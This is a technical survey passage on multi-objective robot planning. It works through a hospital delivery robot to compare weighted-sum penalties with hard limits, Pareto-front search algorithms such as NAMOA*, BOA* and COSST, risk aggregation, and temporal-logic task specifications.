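Engineers usually tune a weight in small steps and expect small changes in behavior. For the hospital robot, raising *w* from 4.4 to 4.5 increases the penalty for a contact only from about 73 minutes to 75. But the planner switches plans at 4.44, so contacts per thousand trips fall from ten to one, and no weight gives a rate in between.

The robot's choice can also change when nobody touches the weight. At *w* = 5, C wins with a score of 105, against 110 for A and 115 for B. Suppose a linen trolley now stands in C's corridor every morning and lengthens the trip from 100 to 110 seconds. C's score rises to 115, and the robot switches to A, which has ten times as many contacts. The planner is still working correctly, so nothing unusual would appear in a log of settings and software errors.

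A planner that minimises time with a limit of five contacts takes B before and after the delay. Limits can also cause jumps. If the estimate for B rose from 5 contacts to 5.1, this planner would switch to C. But that jump would add ten seconds of travel and reduce the number of contacts.

On mornings without the trolley, the weighted planner does better than the limited planner, with one contact per thousand trips instead of five. Averaged over all trips, it also has fewer contacts as long as C is slow on fewer than four trips in nine. A hospital that cares about the yearly total might therefore prefer the weighted planner, but one that has promised the patients along A's corridor at most five contacts per thousand trips can't use it, because it exceeds that rate whenever C is slow.

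Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same weakness in driving in their 2024 review. They note that the best weights may differ between contexts and manoeuvres, and that none of the papers they reviewed used a reward that adapts to context.

### Units, scales and small comforts

A weight is right only for the units it was chosen for, so changing the units can change the robot's choice even though the routes stay the same. If a colleague changes the contact column from contacts per 1,000 trips to contacts per trip and leaves *w* at 5, A's ten contacts become 0.01, the contact term almost vanishes and the robot takes A. If the colleague instead changes seconds to minutes, the travel-time values are divided by 60 and the robot takes E.

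When a robot collects rewards at every time step, the length of the step affects how much a one-time penalty matters. In the 2019 reward with the 10-point collision penalty, the car collects points for speed at each step. If an engineer shortened the simulator's step from a tenth of a second to a twentieth and left the points per step unchanged, the car would make up the penalty in half the time, which would halve the penalty's weight relative to speed.

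A common remedy is to put all objectives on a scale from 0 to 1. For an objective to be minimised, the rescaled cost is

(*c* − lowest *c*) / (highest *c* − lowest *c*)

Jakob and Blume describe this kind of normalisation, with the bounds either estimated or found by optimising each objective separately. In the hospital example, times run from 60 to 160 seconds per trip and contacts from 0.2 to 10 per thousand trips. With equal weights, one extra contact per thousand trips counts as much as 100/9.8, or about 10.2, extra seconds per trip, and the robot takes C. One contact therefore counts as much as nearly three hours of robot time. That figure comes entirely from the ranges, so equal weights are not a neutral choice.

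Taking the ranges from whichever routes are available makes this worse. Suppose someone adds a shortcut through the waiting room to the map, with a travel time of 50 seconds and a contact count of 40. The robot never takes the shortcut, but adding it makes the range of contacts about four times as wide. The weight on each contact falls to the equivalent of 2.8 seconds per trip, and the robot switches from C to A. The designer can prevent this by setting the bounds of each range once and keeping them when the map changes.

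Adding more terms can also let several minor benefits together outweigh one danger. At *w* = 5, C leads A by 5 points. Suppose the designer adds penalties for sharp turns, battery use and floor noise, and C is slightly worse on each, by the equivalent of 2 seconds. C now scores 111 against A's 110, so the robot chooses A, although no single penalty would have caused the switch. Few people would accept nine more contacts per thousand trips in exchange for a quieter floor.

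Small penalties can also add up over time until they exceed the penalty for a collision. In the reward used in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a car loses 500 points for a collision and 22.5 points for each control step it spends 1.5 metres or more to the side of the reference path. A car that swerves that far around an obstacle for 23 steps loses 517.5 points. A collision also ends the drive and forfeits the 200 points for reaching the goal, so the full comparison is more favourable to swerving, but it is still closer than the figures of 500 and 22.5 suggest. Penalties for waiting can accumulate in the same way. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle, for which the growing penalty for lack of progress can exceed the penalty for driving into the obstacle.

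Abouelazm and colleagues' own reward has no penalty for running out of time. They scale each term to between 0 and 1 and set the weights by priority, with 1 for progress and for a new measure of risk, a quarter for driving style and a sixteenth for comfort. In one time step, style and comfort together cannot outweigh the full risk penalty, though over four steps they can. In simulated intersections, adding the risk measure cut the share of runs ending in a collision from 35.5 to 19.6 percent at the lowest traffic density tested, and from 62.7 to 38.8 percent at the highest. But the share of runs ending off the road rose from 0.2 to 7.3 percent at the lowest density, and from zero to 12.8 percent at the highest. Abouelazm and colleagues regard this as a necessary trade-off. Part of the safety gained from fewer collisions was offset by more runs ending off the road, which collision rates alone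 would not have shown.

Another approach is to multiply the reward by penalties instead of adding them to it. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) noticed that a popular summed reward sometimes taught cars to wait at green lights. The reward gave the car points at every step for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car could collect points by sitting through the green and waiting for the next red. Their replacement gives points only for the share of the route completed, up to 100 in total. Minor faults multiply the points for that step by a factor between 0 and 1, and a collision ends the drive and subtracts one more point. Minor faults can therefore reduce the gain from driving but cannot turn it into a loss. On a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, the resulting planner scored 64, which was 42 points more than the planner trained with the older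 reward.

This reward would still fail Knox and colleagues' parking test, since a crash halfway earns 49 points and staying parked earns none. Finishing safely earns 100, so the flaw would show only when the car must choose between a risky way forward and stopping. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) also multiplies its comfort terms, but it scores any 3.2-second stretch that contains a collision at a flat −5, regardless of how much progress the car made.

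### Tuning a penalty to meet a requirement

A hospital that wants at most five contacts could keep its weighted sum and adjust *w* until the chosen route complies. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against this practice in the training of neural networks. Engineers often add a requirement to the quantity that training minimises, multiplied by a fixed weight called a penalty coefficient. The paper isn't about robots, but the formula is the same.

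In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. A penalty of 0.001 left 84.5 percent active and a penalty of 1 left 25.3 percent. Five more runs with penalties between these values left 68.1, 54.2, 39.0, 46.9 and 50.5 percent active. The researchers stopped there because they had decided to accept anything within one percentage point of the target. The search took seven complete training runs. Accuracy on the training data stayed above 99.9 percent in all of them, so the experiment does not show that setting the penalty too high reduces accuracy.

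In the other experiment, a simple classifier for 400 points in two classes had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalties from 0 to 100, and none gave an average of 70 percent. A penalty of 1 gave 54 percent, and the next one up, 2.15, gave 75 percent with an accuracy of 74 percent. Adjusting the weight during training with a Lagrange multiplier gave 70 percent for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried, with an accuracy of 84 percent. They concede that a finer sweep might find a penalty that works. That is quite likely, because the adjusted weight settled at 1.83, between 1 and 2.15.

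These are small experiments, and search time matters less for route planning, where one run can take a fraction of a second instead of minutes or hours. Their argument about accountability applies fully to robots. Raising a limit from five contacts to ten visibly changes the requirement, and somebody will ask who approved it. Lowering *w* from 4.5 to 4.4 puts the hospital robot on the same ten-contact route but looks like routine tuning. With a weighted sum, anyone can still measure the contacts, but the planner contains no stated limit to compare them with.

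Ramirez and colleagues accept that weights are better for a preference, for one objective among several, or for a quantity with no clear threshold. They also accept that fixed penalties are easy to use and often give decent results. But they argue that when a requirement is non-negotiable, a decent trade-off is not the same as meeting it. Training with limits can be harder and may oscillate or diverge, but they argue that the penalised problem is just as irregular and only moves the difficulty into choosing the penalty. Whether a network is trained with limits or penalties, it may meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data.

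For the hospital, this suggests using weights for battery use, floor noise and perhaps brushed sleeves, where nobody can name a threshold. Jakob and Blume add a practical reason to use limits where a threshold exists. People who know the application are familiar with the values of its objectives, so they find bounds easier to estimate than weights.

### Checking the weights

The easiest check is to run the planner over a wide range of weights and record the score, the chosen route and its contacts for each. For the hospital, this shows that a weight of 5 is close to 4.44, where the chosen route changes, and 10 is further away.

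The engineer should then repeat the planning under conditions the robot is likely to meet. The table gives the route and its contacts per 1,000 trips.

| Conditions | *w* = 5 | *w* = 10 | Limit of 5 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual times | C, 1 | C, 1 | B, 5 |
| C slows to 110 seconds | A, 10 | C, 1 | B, 5 |
| C closed | A, 10 | B, 5 | B, 5 |
| B and C closed | A, 10 | A, 10 | E, 0.2 |

Doubling the weight fixes the first two problems but not the last. With B and C closed, A scores 160 at *w* = 10 and E scores 162, so the robot takes A, which is 100 seconds faster but has fifty times as many contacts. A weight above 10.2 would avoid this, until some other combination of delays and closures required a higher one.

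A planner that learns normally has to be retrained for each weight in a sweep. Sisask and colleagues avoid this by giving the driving program most of the weights as inputs and varying them at random during training. The same trained program can then drive cautiously or carelessly, depending on the weights it receives.

The recorded safety level has to be measured from the robot's behavior, because the penalty total can miss dangerous actions. The simulator that Sisask and colleagues used for training penalizes a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covers only the lane entering the intersection. They inspected 110 red-light violations in a separate benchmark, and in about 16 percent of them the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. A higher weight on the red-light penalty would only have made that detour more attractive.

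Changed conditions should include other people's behaviour as well as delays. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports on driving programs trained among copies of themselves, some with a simple reward and some with added terms for comfort and lane position. Both kinds had low collision rates among cars that drove as they did, but neither kept its low rate among cars that followed a standard car-following model, even after 100 billion steps of training.

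## Searching within a limit and searching for the whole front

With a hard limit, the designer does not have to choose a weight, but the search is harder. The planner cannot keep only the best path to each place, as it can with a weighted sum, because the path that looks best at a junction may break the limit later.

Suppose the hospital robot can take two paths to a junction. One takes 20 seconds and has 4 contacts per 1,000 trips, written (20, 4). The other is (35, 1). The only path from the junction to the laboratory adds (40, 3), and the limit for the whole route is 5 contacts per 1,000 trips. If the planner keeps only the faster path to the junction, it reaches the laboratory at (60, 7), which breaks the limit, and it reports that no plan exists. If it keeps both paths, it finds a route at (75, 4), which is within the limit.

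Checking the limit at the junction does not prevent the error, because the faster path has only 4 contacts at that point. If the planner instead kept the path with the fewest contacts, it would avoid the error here, but with a limit of 7 it would return the 75-second plan and miss the 60-second one.

If a planner reports that no plan meets a contact limit, an engineer can check the report by running an ordinary search that minimises contacts alone. If the lowest total is within the limit, the report is false. This test is conclusive for one limit but not for two. Among the five hospital routes, A takes 60 seconds, which meets a deadline of 95 seconds, and E has 0.2 contacts, which meets a limit of 4, but no route meets both.

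### Multi-objective A\*

Multi-objective A\* can keep several paths to each place. *Enhanced Multi-Objective A\* Using Balanced Binary Search Trees* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) describes the structure that most versions share. For each path, the search records the place the path has reached and its costs so far, *g*, then adds *h*, a lower bound on the costs of the rest of the trip. The sum *f* = *g* + *h* is a lower bound on the path's total costs.

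The usual way to get these bounds is to run Dijkstra's algorithm backwards from the goal once for each objective. *Asynchronous Parallel Search for Exact Multi-Objective Shortest Paths with Versioned Frontier Snapshots* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses this method. One run gives the shortest remaining time from every place, and another gives the fewest remaining contacts. The two values may come from different paths, so perhaps no single path achieves both, but no path can improve on either value.

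The search keeps a list of unfinished paths and repeats these steps:

1. Take the path with the lowest *f* from the list, comparing times first and contacts only where times tie.
2. Discard it if a path already stored at the same place is at least as good on every objective.
3. Discard it if a finished plan is at least as good as its *f* on every objective.
4. Otherwise store it. If it has reached the goal, it is a finished plan.
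5. If it has not, extend it by one leg in every possible direction, put each new path through the same two checks, and add the survivors to the list.

When the list is empty, the finished plans make up the front, with one plan for each distinct set of costs.

Two additions to the junction example show both checks at work. A third way to the junction costs (45, 2). There is also a side corridor, which the robot reaches at (30, 5) and from which it can go on to the laboratory for either (50, 4) or (70, 1). The lower bound from the side corridor is therefore (50, 1). After the robot leaves the ward, the search proceeds like this:

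| Path taken from the list | Costs so far | Lowest possible total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast way to the junction | (20, 4) | (60, 7) | store and extend |
| Fast way to the laboratory | (60, 7) | (60, 7) | finished plan |
| Slow way to the junction | (35, 1) | (75, 4) | store and extend |
| Slow way to the laboratory | (75, 4) | (75, 4) | finished plan |
| Side corridor | (30, 5) | (80, 6) | discard, because the plan at (75, 4) is better |
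| Third way to the junction | (45, 2) | (85, 5) | discard, because (35, 1) reaches the same junction |

The front consists of (60, 7) and (75, 4). The search didn't need to go past the side corridor because even the most optimistic total from there was worse than a plan it had already found.

### One plan or the whole front

To search within a limit, the planner also discards any path whose lowest possible total of contacts exceeds the limit. With a limit of 5, it drops the fast way at the junction, because the 4 contacts so far and the 3 still to come make 7. It also drops the side corridor. It can then stop at the first plan that reaches the laboratory, because it takes paths in order of their lowest possible time and no remaining path can be faster. It returns (75, 4) after extending only one path beyond the ward.

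If the list runs out before any path reaches the goal, that proves no route on the map meets the limit. The sampling-based motion planners described earlier cannot give such a proof. The proof covers only mapped routes, so a corridor missing from the map can make a solvable problem look impossible.

Searching for the whole front takes longer, but the engineer can then change the limit without searching again. From the hospital's front of A, B, C and E, a limit of 5 contacts gives B, a limit of 3 gives C and a limit of 0.5 gives E. Salzman and colleagues describe work that falls between searching within a limit and searching for the whole front. It looks for a single plan on the front that meets an upper limit on every objective.

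### From NAMOA\* to parallel search

A search that stores many paths spends much of its time comparing them. In *Bridging Multi-Valued Heuristics and Dimensionality Reduction in Multi-Objective Search*, Wolff, Felner and Salzman (2026) call these dominance checks the main computational bottleneck, and much of the progress since 2005 has come from making them faster.

In that year Lawrence Mandow and José-Luis Pérez-de-la-Cruz published NAMOA\*, a successor to the original multi-objective A\* of 1991. It compared paths on every objective. A 2015 version, NAMOA\*dr, skips the comparison on one objective. Because the search takes paths in order of time, each path it takes at a junction is at least as slow as the ones it took there before. The third way to the junction therefore can't be faster than the slow way, so the search only has to compare their contacts, 2 against 1.

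With two objectives, this leaves a single number to compare, so the search only needs to store the lowest number of contacts found so far at each place. BOA\*, from 2020, is based on this and also delays some checks until it is about to extend a path. Each check takes the same short time however many paths the search has stored. Ren and colleagues put the speedup over earlier methods at around a factor of ten.

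With three or more objectives, several numbers remain. Ren and colleagues' own algorithm, EMOA\*, keeps them in a sorted tree, so that a check can skip branches that cannot contain a better path. In one of their examples, a new path costs (13, 9, 9, 9). The search ignores the 13, finds (9, 9, 7) in the tree and discards the path. With three to five objectives, EMOA\* ran up to ten times faster than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. But simpler storage can be faster in practice, according to Xu and colleagues, who cite a later algorithm, LTMOA\*, that uses plain arrays with delayed checks.

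Better lower bounds also reduce the work of searching. Suppose the plans finished so far have costs (60, 7) and (90, 6). Neither rules out the side corridor, whose lower bound is (80, 6). But the only two routes onward from the corridor give totals of (80, 9) and (100, 6), and the finished plans dominate both. A search that stored these two totals as separate bounds, instead of combining the lowest value of each cost into one bound, could discard the corridor at once.

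With several bounds per place, the search may take paths to that place out of time order. If it then skips the comparison of times, it may lose plans on the front. Wolff and colleagues' algorithm skips the comparison by default, but makes it in full when it detects a path arriving out of order. The algorithm matched or beat NAMOA\*dr, and was more than ten times faster on some problems.

Xu and colleagues spread one search over many processor threads. Some threads extend paths, and each of the others maintains the stored paths for its own set of places. The threads that extend paths read published copies of the stored sets, so they never wait for an update. A copy may be slightly out of date, but this cannot cause a path to be wrongly discarded. If a path in the old copy dominates a new one, any path that has since replaced the old path also dominates the new one.

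On problems that both methods solved, this method was up to 46.9 times faster than the best single-threaded search and up to 7.05 times faster than the best parallel one. Xu and colleagues also tested 20 objectives on a network of 180 places, where the single-threaded searches left many problems unsolved after an hour. One version of their search was 3.34 times faster on that network than the best parallel competitor and used about a sixtieth of the memory. A year earlier, Salzman and colleagues had written that most algorithms scale poorly beyond two or three objectives. The new results show that search can handle more objectives, but a map of 180 places is small for a robot.

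### How large a front can get

No comparison method helps if the front is very large. Suppose a route passes *n* junctions, numbered 0 to *n* − 1, and at junction *i* the robot chooses between costs of (2ⁱ, 0) and (0, 2ⁱ). With two junctions, the possible totals are (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3).

With n junctions, time and contacts add up to 2ⁿ − 1 for every plan, so a plan that is lower on one must be higher on the other, and no plan dominates another. Each combination of choices gives a different split between the two, so the front has 2ⁿ plans, which is 1,024 for ten junctions and 1,048,576 for twenty.

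An engineer who varied the weight in a weighted sum would see almost none of this. At any weight below 1, the planner returns the plan that takes no time, and at any weight above 1, it returns the plan with no contacts. At exactly 1, all the plans tie.

Computing the front is NP-hard, and Salzman and colleagues note that even deciding whether a given path belongs to it is NP-hard. They also mention fronts on large road networks that contain thousands of plans, too many for a person to look through.

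A limit and coarse figures can keep the number of stored paths small. The chain of junctions needs costs that double at each junction, reaching 524,288 at the twentieth. If the hospital records contacts in tenths and sets a limit of 5, paths within the limit can have only 51 different contact values, from 0 to 5.0. The search needs only the fastest path for each value, so it stores at most 51 paths per place. A second risk with the same limit and rounding would raise the maximum to 51 × 51, or 2,601. The designer should round each leg's contacts up so that any plan that passes on the rounded figures also passes on the exact ones, although this will reject some plans that are just within the limit.

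### Approximating the front

Often the engineer does not need every plan, only one close to each. A plan π′ approximately dominates a plan π when

*c*ᵢ(π′) ≤ (1 + εᵢ) *c*ᵢ(π) for every objective *i*

An ε-approximate front is a set of plans that contains such a stand-in for every plan on the true front. With ε = 0.1 for both objectives, eleven well-chosen plans can stand in for all 1,048,576 in the chain of twenty junctions.

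The simplest way to compute an approximate front is to relax the comparison between unfinished paths and finished plans. The search discards an unfinished path if some finished plan is within 10 percent of the path's lowest possible total on every objective. It still compares unfinished paths with each other exactly, because small errors allowed at each junction would build up.

More specialised algorithms save more. Salzman and colleagues write that early schemes with good theoretical guarantees were often impractical on graphs of about 10,000 places. A\*pex, from 2022, works for any number of objectives and handles paths together when they end at the same place and have similar costs. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) calls it arguably the state of the art for approximate fronts.

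An approximate front can leave out a route that meets the hard limits. Route C takes 100 seconds, 11.1 percent longer than B's 90, and has fewer contacts. With ε = 0.12, C can stand in for B, and the approximate front may consist of A, C and E, the same three routes that a weighted sum returns. If the laboratory has a deadline of 95 seconds and a limit of 5 contacts, an engineer looking at this front would again conclude that no route meets both, although B does. The planner can avoid this by applying the limits during the search, because it would then reject C for missing the deadline before C could replace B.

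Salzman and colleagues define the approximation error of a set of plans as the smallest ε for which the set passes. The set of A, C and E has an error of 0.111, so it is a good approximation for somebody with no deadline.

### Covering the front with well-chosen weights

Many robot planners can minimise only a single score. An engineer can still approximate part of the front by running such a planner with different weights. Evenly spaced weights waste most of the runs, because many runs return the same plan.

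Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, choose the weights one at a time. They measure how badly a known plan serves a new weight by its regret:

regret = score of the known plan at the new weight − lowest possible score at that weight

At *w* = 6, for example, A scores 120 and C scores 106, so using A instead of C gives a regret of 14. The aim is to find a small set of weights whose plans keep regret low at every other weight.

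Each plan's score is a straight line when plotted against the weight. The lowest score follows whichever line is lowest, so it forms a concave curve, one that never bends upwards. Between two weights the planner has tried, this curve lies on or above the straight line joining their lowest scores, and never above the lines of the known plans. The gap between these bounds shows, without another run of the planner, how large the regret could be. The algorithm next tries the weight where the gap is widest.

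For the hospital, the method would start by minimising only time, which gives plan A, and then only contacts, which gives plan E. Their lines cross at *w* = 10.2, where both score 162. A run at that weight returns plan C, which scores 110. C's line crosses A's at 4.44 and E's at 75, and runs at those two weights return no new plans. After these five runs the gap is zero at every weight, so no other weight can return a better-scoring plan.

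In *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues tested the method on paths for a vehicle with a limited turning circle, trading length against discomfort. With seven weights, its worst regret averaged 0.03, compared with 0.14 for evenly spaced weights and 0.10 for an earlier adaptive method. With four objectives and 24 weights, it averaged 0.05, compared with 0.34 for evenly spaced weights and 0.44 for the earlier adaptive method.

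The original algorithm assumes that the planner always finds the best plan for a given weight. In a test in which 20 robots had to visit 20 sites before deadlines, Botros and colleagues used a planner that finds good plans but not always the best. The original algorithm stopped improving after three iterations, and evenly spaced weights eventually did better. A version that keeps every plan found so far and reuses the best one for each weight fixed this. When the planner had plenty of computing time, seven weights chosen this way did as well as 22 evenly spaced ones.

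None of this helps find unsupported plans. In the hospital example, the five runs bring the regret to zero at every weight but still miss B. The method is good for tuning a weighted sum or showing someone the range of plans it can return, but zero regret is no evidence that a pair of limits is impossible to meet.

### Continuous motion

The graph searches above need a finite map. A moving vehicle can have any position, heading and speed, so two randomly generated paths almost never reach exactly the same state. The planner would therefore rarely have two paths to compare.

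The planner Stable Sparse RRT (SST) gets around this by treating nearby states as one place. It grows a tree of motions from the start. At each step it picks a state in the tree, applies a random control for a random time and, if the motion avoids collisions, considers adding the new state. It keeps only the lowest-cost state in each small neighbourhood. This pruning keeps the tree small, but under a limit it brings back the problem at the junction.

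Razzaq and colleagues show this with a flytrap, an enclosure the robot can leave only through a narrow passage. The robot has to minimise path length while keeping its exposure to a high-cost region below a limit. The shortest way to the passage runs through that region and uses up nearly all the allowed exposure. SST keeps this path and deletes the longer, safer ones that reach the same neighbourhood. The planner then cannot get from the passage to the goal without breaking the limit.

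SST found a valid plan in 11 of 100 runs, each lasting 30 seconds. Even when Razzaq and colleagues let SST run for 300 seconds, the path it kept at the passage could not be continued within the limit.

Their constrained planner, COSST, found a valid plan in every run. In each neighbourhood it keeps all the undominated states that are still within the limit, so it retains the longer, safer path but builds a larger tree. When a lower bound on the remaining cost is available, COSST can also discard states that cannot reach the goal within the limit, as the graph search does.

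However, COSST keeps states that exceed the limit by up to a small buffer. It does this because randomly generated motions only come close to the best plan, and a close approximation may run slightly over the limit even when the best plan does not. Its guarantee allows the returned plan to exceed the limit too. An engineer who needs a hard limit can lower COSST's limit by the size of the buffer, or check the finished plan and reject it if it is over.

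POSST, the version for the whole front, has no limit and keeps undominated states as long as their costs differ by more than a chosen amount. Razzaq and colleagues prove that if the search runs long enough, then for every plan π\* on the front that leaves enough room for small deviations, POSST almost surely finds a plan π with

*c*ᵢ(π) ≤ (1 + (δ*K*ᵢ + εᵢ) / Δ*c*ᵢ) × *c*ᵢ(π\*) for every objective *i*

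The proof divides π\* into segments. In the bound, δ is the largest allowed deviation from π\*, *K*ᵢ is how fast the cost can change with that deviation, εᵢ is the chosen difference in cost, and Δ*c*ᵢ is the lowest cost of any segment. If each segment costs at least 5, and deviation and rounding together add at most 0.5 to each, the plan's cost is within 10 percent of π\*'s. The bound does not limit how long the search takes.

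In a simple simulated workspace, POSST found an average of 50 plans in 60 seconds, and these covered about 80 percent of the area that the true front dominates. A smaller εᵢ approximates the front more closely but makes the tree larger and slows progress, so Razzaq and colleagues recommend a moderate value when time is short.

In a cluttered workspace with a car-like robot, a single 30-second run of POSST found 124 plans and covered the front better than 101 weighted-sum runs that took 3,030 seconds in total. Many of the weighted-sum runs were redundant because path length had a larger numerical range than the other objective, so every weight ratio above about 0.5 led to the same plan.

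All these experiments were simulations with two objectives and stationary obstacles. Thirty seconds is also too long for a robot that has to react to people.

### Risks that do not add up

So far, discarding a dominated path at a junction has been safe because costs add along the path, but some risk measures don't add. Razzaq and colleagues' proofs assume sums, yet one of their test objectives is the clearance where the path comes nearest to an obstacle, which is not a sum. A single worst-point measure like this does little harm. If one path has come closer to an obstacle than another, continuing both along the same route can make their clearances equal but cannot reverse their order.

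When several such risks combine into one total, the order can reverse. *Generalizing Multi-Objective Search via Objective-Aggregation Functions* (Peer, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot arm that has to reach a milk carton in a crowded refrigerator without knowing exactly where the other items are. Nested regions called shadows surround each item, and the probability of a collision rises as the arm goes deeper into them.

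An item does not move between two moments when the arm passes it, so a second pass at the same distance adds no new risk. The risk from one item is therefore the highest value anywhere along the path. If the positions of the items are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₘ)

where *r*ⱼ is the risk from item *j*.

Suppose two paths reach the same place, the first with a risk of 0.3 from the first item and the second with a risk of 0.2 from the second item. The only way on has a risk of 0.9 from the first item. On the first path, the risk from the first item rises to 0.9, which is also the total risk. The second path now has risks from both items, and its total is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, so it ends with the higher risk even though its risk was lower halfway.

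If the two paths are equally long, a search that compares total risks discards the one at 0.3 and loses the better plan. With a limit of 0.91, it would report that no plan exists, even if it could keep several paths at each place.

To fix this, the search treats each item's risk as a separate objective until the path is complete. The two paths then have risks of (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2), and neither dominates the other, so the search keeps both. But with 12 items this means 13 objectives, including path length. The straightforward method computes the whole front for all 13, then works out each plan's total risk and discards the dominated plans, which are most of those it computed.

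Peer and colleagues use the separate risks only to compare unfinished paths at the same place. To compare an unfinished path with a finished plan, the search uses total risk and length. This is safe because total risk never falls as a path gets longer. A finished plan with a total risk of 0.25 rules out any longer path that has already reached 0.3, whichever items the risk comes from.

They compared this with the straightforward method on four problems, using NAMOA\*dr for both.

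| Problem | Objectives tracked during the search | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot among rectangular obstacles | up to 13 | up to 5,000 times |
| Robot arm with five links at a refrigerator shelf | 13 | at least 10 to 19 times |
| Surgical robot inside the chest cavity | 4 | about 5 times |
| Road routes with paved and unpaved stretches | 3 | 2 to 10 times |

The figures for the robot arm come from a single task, and they are minimums because the straightforward method had not finished when it reached its 1,500-second limit. The new method took 152 seconds to find the exact front and 80 seconds with ε = 0.2, so it can solve the problem, but not quickly.

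The road problem has no obstacles, but it needs the same care. The planner minimises total length and the longest unbroken stretch of unpaved road. Two paths may reach a junction with equal values for both, while one has just left a paved road and the other is already two kilometres into an unpaved stretch. If the road ahead is unpaved, the second path may end up worse, so the search also has to track the length of the current unpaved stretch.

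The hospital robot doesn't need this, because expected contacts add exactly from leg to leg. A designer who replaces them with a probability of collision has to check how the risks combine and whether they are independent. For example, a robot that misjudges its own position also misjudges its distance from every obstacle. In the refrigerator example, if the arm could hit the second item only when it also hits the first, both paths would have a total risk of 0.9.

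## Pareto fronts in robot task planning, and choosing a plan from them

The searches described so far need only a map, a start and a destination. A hospital robot's instructions are often longer, for example "Visit the pharmacy, then the ward, and never enter the sterile room while carrying waste." To check a plan against these instructions, the planner has to track the robot's location, what it has done and what it is carrying. Once each state includes this information, the same graph searches can return a Pareto front.

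### From a sentence to a graph

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It starts from simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the ward", and joins them with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and operators about time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the main ones:

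- *F* a: a holds now or at some later point.
- *G* a: a holds at every point.
- *X* a: a holds at the next step.
- a *U* b: b holds at some point, and a holds until then.

The hospital instruction becomes

*F*(pharmacy ∧ *F* ward) ∧ *G* ¬(sterile ∧ waste)

This formula allows the robot to visit the ward first, as long as it goes there again after the pharmacy. To forbid the early visit, the designer must add ¬ward *U* pharmacy. The position of "not" matters even more. *G* ¬sterile keeps the robot out of the sterile room at all times, but a robot satisfies ¬*G* sterile if it spends a single moment outside the room. An example formula in Tumova and colleagues' survey, meant to keep a robot off an epoxy floor, has this error and only rules out staying on the floor forever. Designers can catch such errors by testing the formula on a few plans that should fail.

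Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that processes the events of a plan one by one and records progress. The delivery part of the hospital formula needs three stages: 0 before the robot reaches the pharmacy, 1 after the pharmacy, and 2 once it has also reached the ward. The planner pairs every robot state with every stage to form a graph called the product. Each action in the product moves the robot and updates the stage.

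Suppose the robot starts in a corridor with a bag of waste. The pharmacy is 20 seconds away. From there the robot can reach the ward in 20 seconds through the sterile room or in 50 seconds through the public lobby. It can also spend 40 seconds emptying its waste into a chute in the corridor before setting off. The staff prefer it to stay out of the lobby.

The robot can be in any of four places, with or without waste, which gives eight robot states. Combining these with the three stages gives 24 product states. The safety rule deletes the three states in which the robot is in the sterile room with waste. The robot can reach only nine of the other 21 by the time it finishes, because many combinations, such as being in the pharmacy at stage 0, never occur. The preference about the lobby becomes a second cost of 1 per crossing and deletes no states.

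| Plan | Seconds | Lobby crossings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the waste, go through the sterile room | 40 | 0 | deleted by the safety rule |
| Keep the waste, go through the lobby | 70 | 1 | on the front |
| Empty the waste, go through the sterile room | 80 | 0 | on the front |
| Empty the waste, go through the lobby | 110 | 1 | dominated |

Without the safety rule, the first plan would dominate all the others. If the designer had made the rule a 20-second penalty instead, the first plan would score 60 and still be the best. Deleting the states removes the plan no matter how much time it saves.

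Some rules depend on what the robot has already done. If a robot that has carried waste must be disinfected before it enters the sterile room, the automaton needs an extra stage for "not yet disinfected", and the planner deletes the states that combine this stage with the sterile room. For an endless task, such as patrolling the wards, the search looks for a path followed by a loop that the robot can repeat. If the search finds nothing, no plan in the model obeys the formula. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice.

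Some planners maximise how well a plan satisfies a formula instead of requiring the plan to satisfy it. This is common in signal temporal logic, which works with continuous measurements. The rule "always stay at least 0.5 metres from people" has a value equal to the robot's smallest distance from anyone along the path, in metres, minus 0.5. A path that comes as close as 0.3 metres to someone scores −0.2, and the planner will return it if every other path scores lower. To make the rule a hard limit, the designer has to require a value of at least zero.

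### Order of tasks against total cost

When a robot has several tasks, people may care about the order in which it does them. *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks* (Amorese and Lahijanian, 2023) puts this preference on one axis of a Pareto front and the plan's total cost, such as time or energy, on the other. The tasks are hard requirements, so in the standard version every plan on the front completes all of them.

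The user supplies a function that turns the costs the robot has accumulated when it finishes each task into a single preference cost. For example, the robot should finish tasks 1, 2 and 3 in that order, but it finishes them after 20, 5 and 10 units of cost. In the right order, it would finish them after 5, 10 and 20 units. Task 1 is 15 units late and the other two are early, so the preference cost is 15.

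The planner builds one automaton per task, combines them with the robot's model, and runs the two-objective search BOA\* on the product. In a simulation with five food-delivery tasks on a 20 × 20 grid, the plan at one end of the front followed the preferred order exactly. Towards the other end, the robot travelled less by working on several deliveries at once.

Amorese and Lahijanian also used the planner on a real robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to sanitise and put away a blue block and a pink one, preferably in that order, but the pink block lay on top of an arch that the blue block supported. A hard rule required a block on top to have two blocks under it. In the lowest-cost plan, the arm dealt with the pink block first. To keep to the preferred order, it had to move the pink block aside, deal with the blue one and then return to the pink one.

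The number of tasks strongly affects the running time. The table gives average times from 100 random trials on a 10 × 10 grid. Each task had an automaton with five states, so each additional task made the product five times as large.

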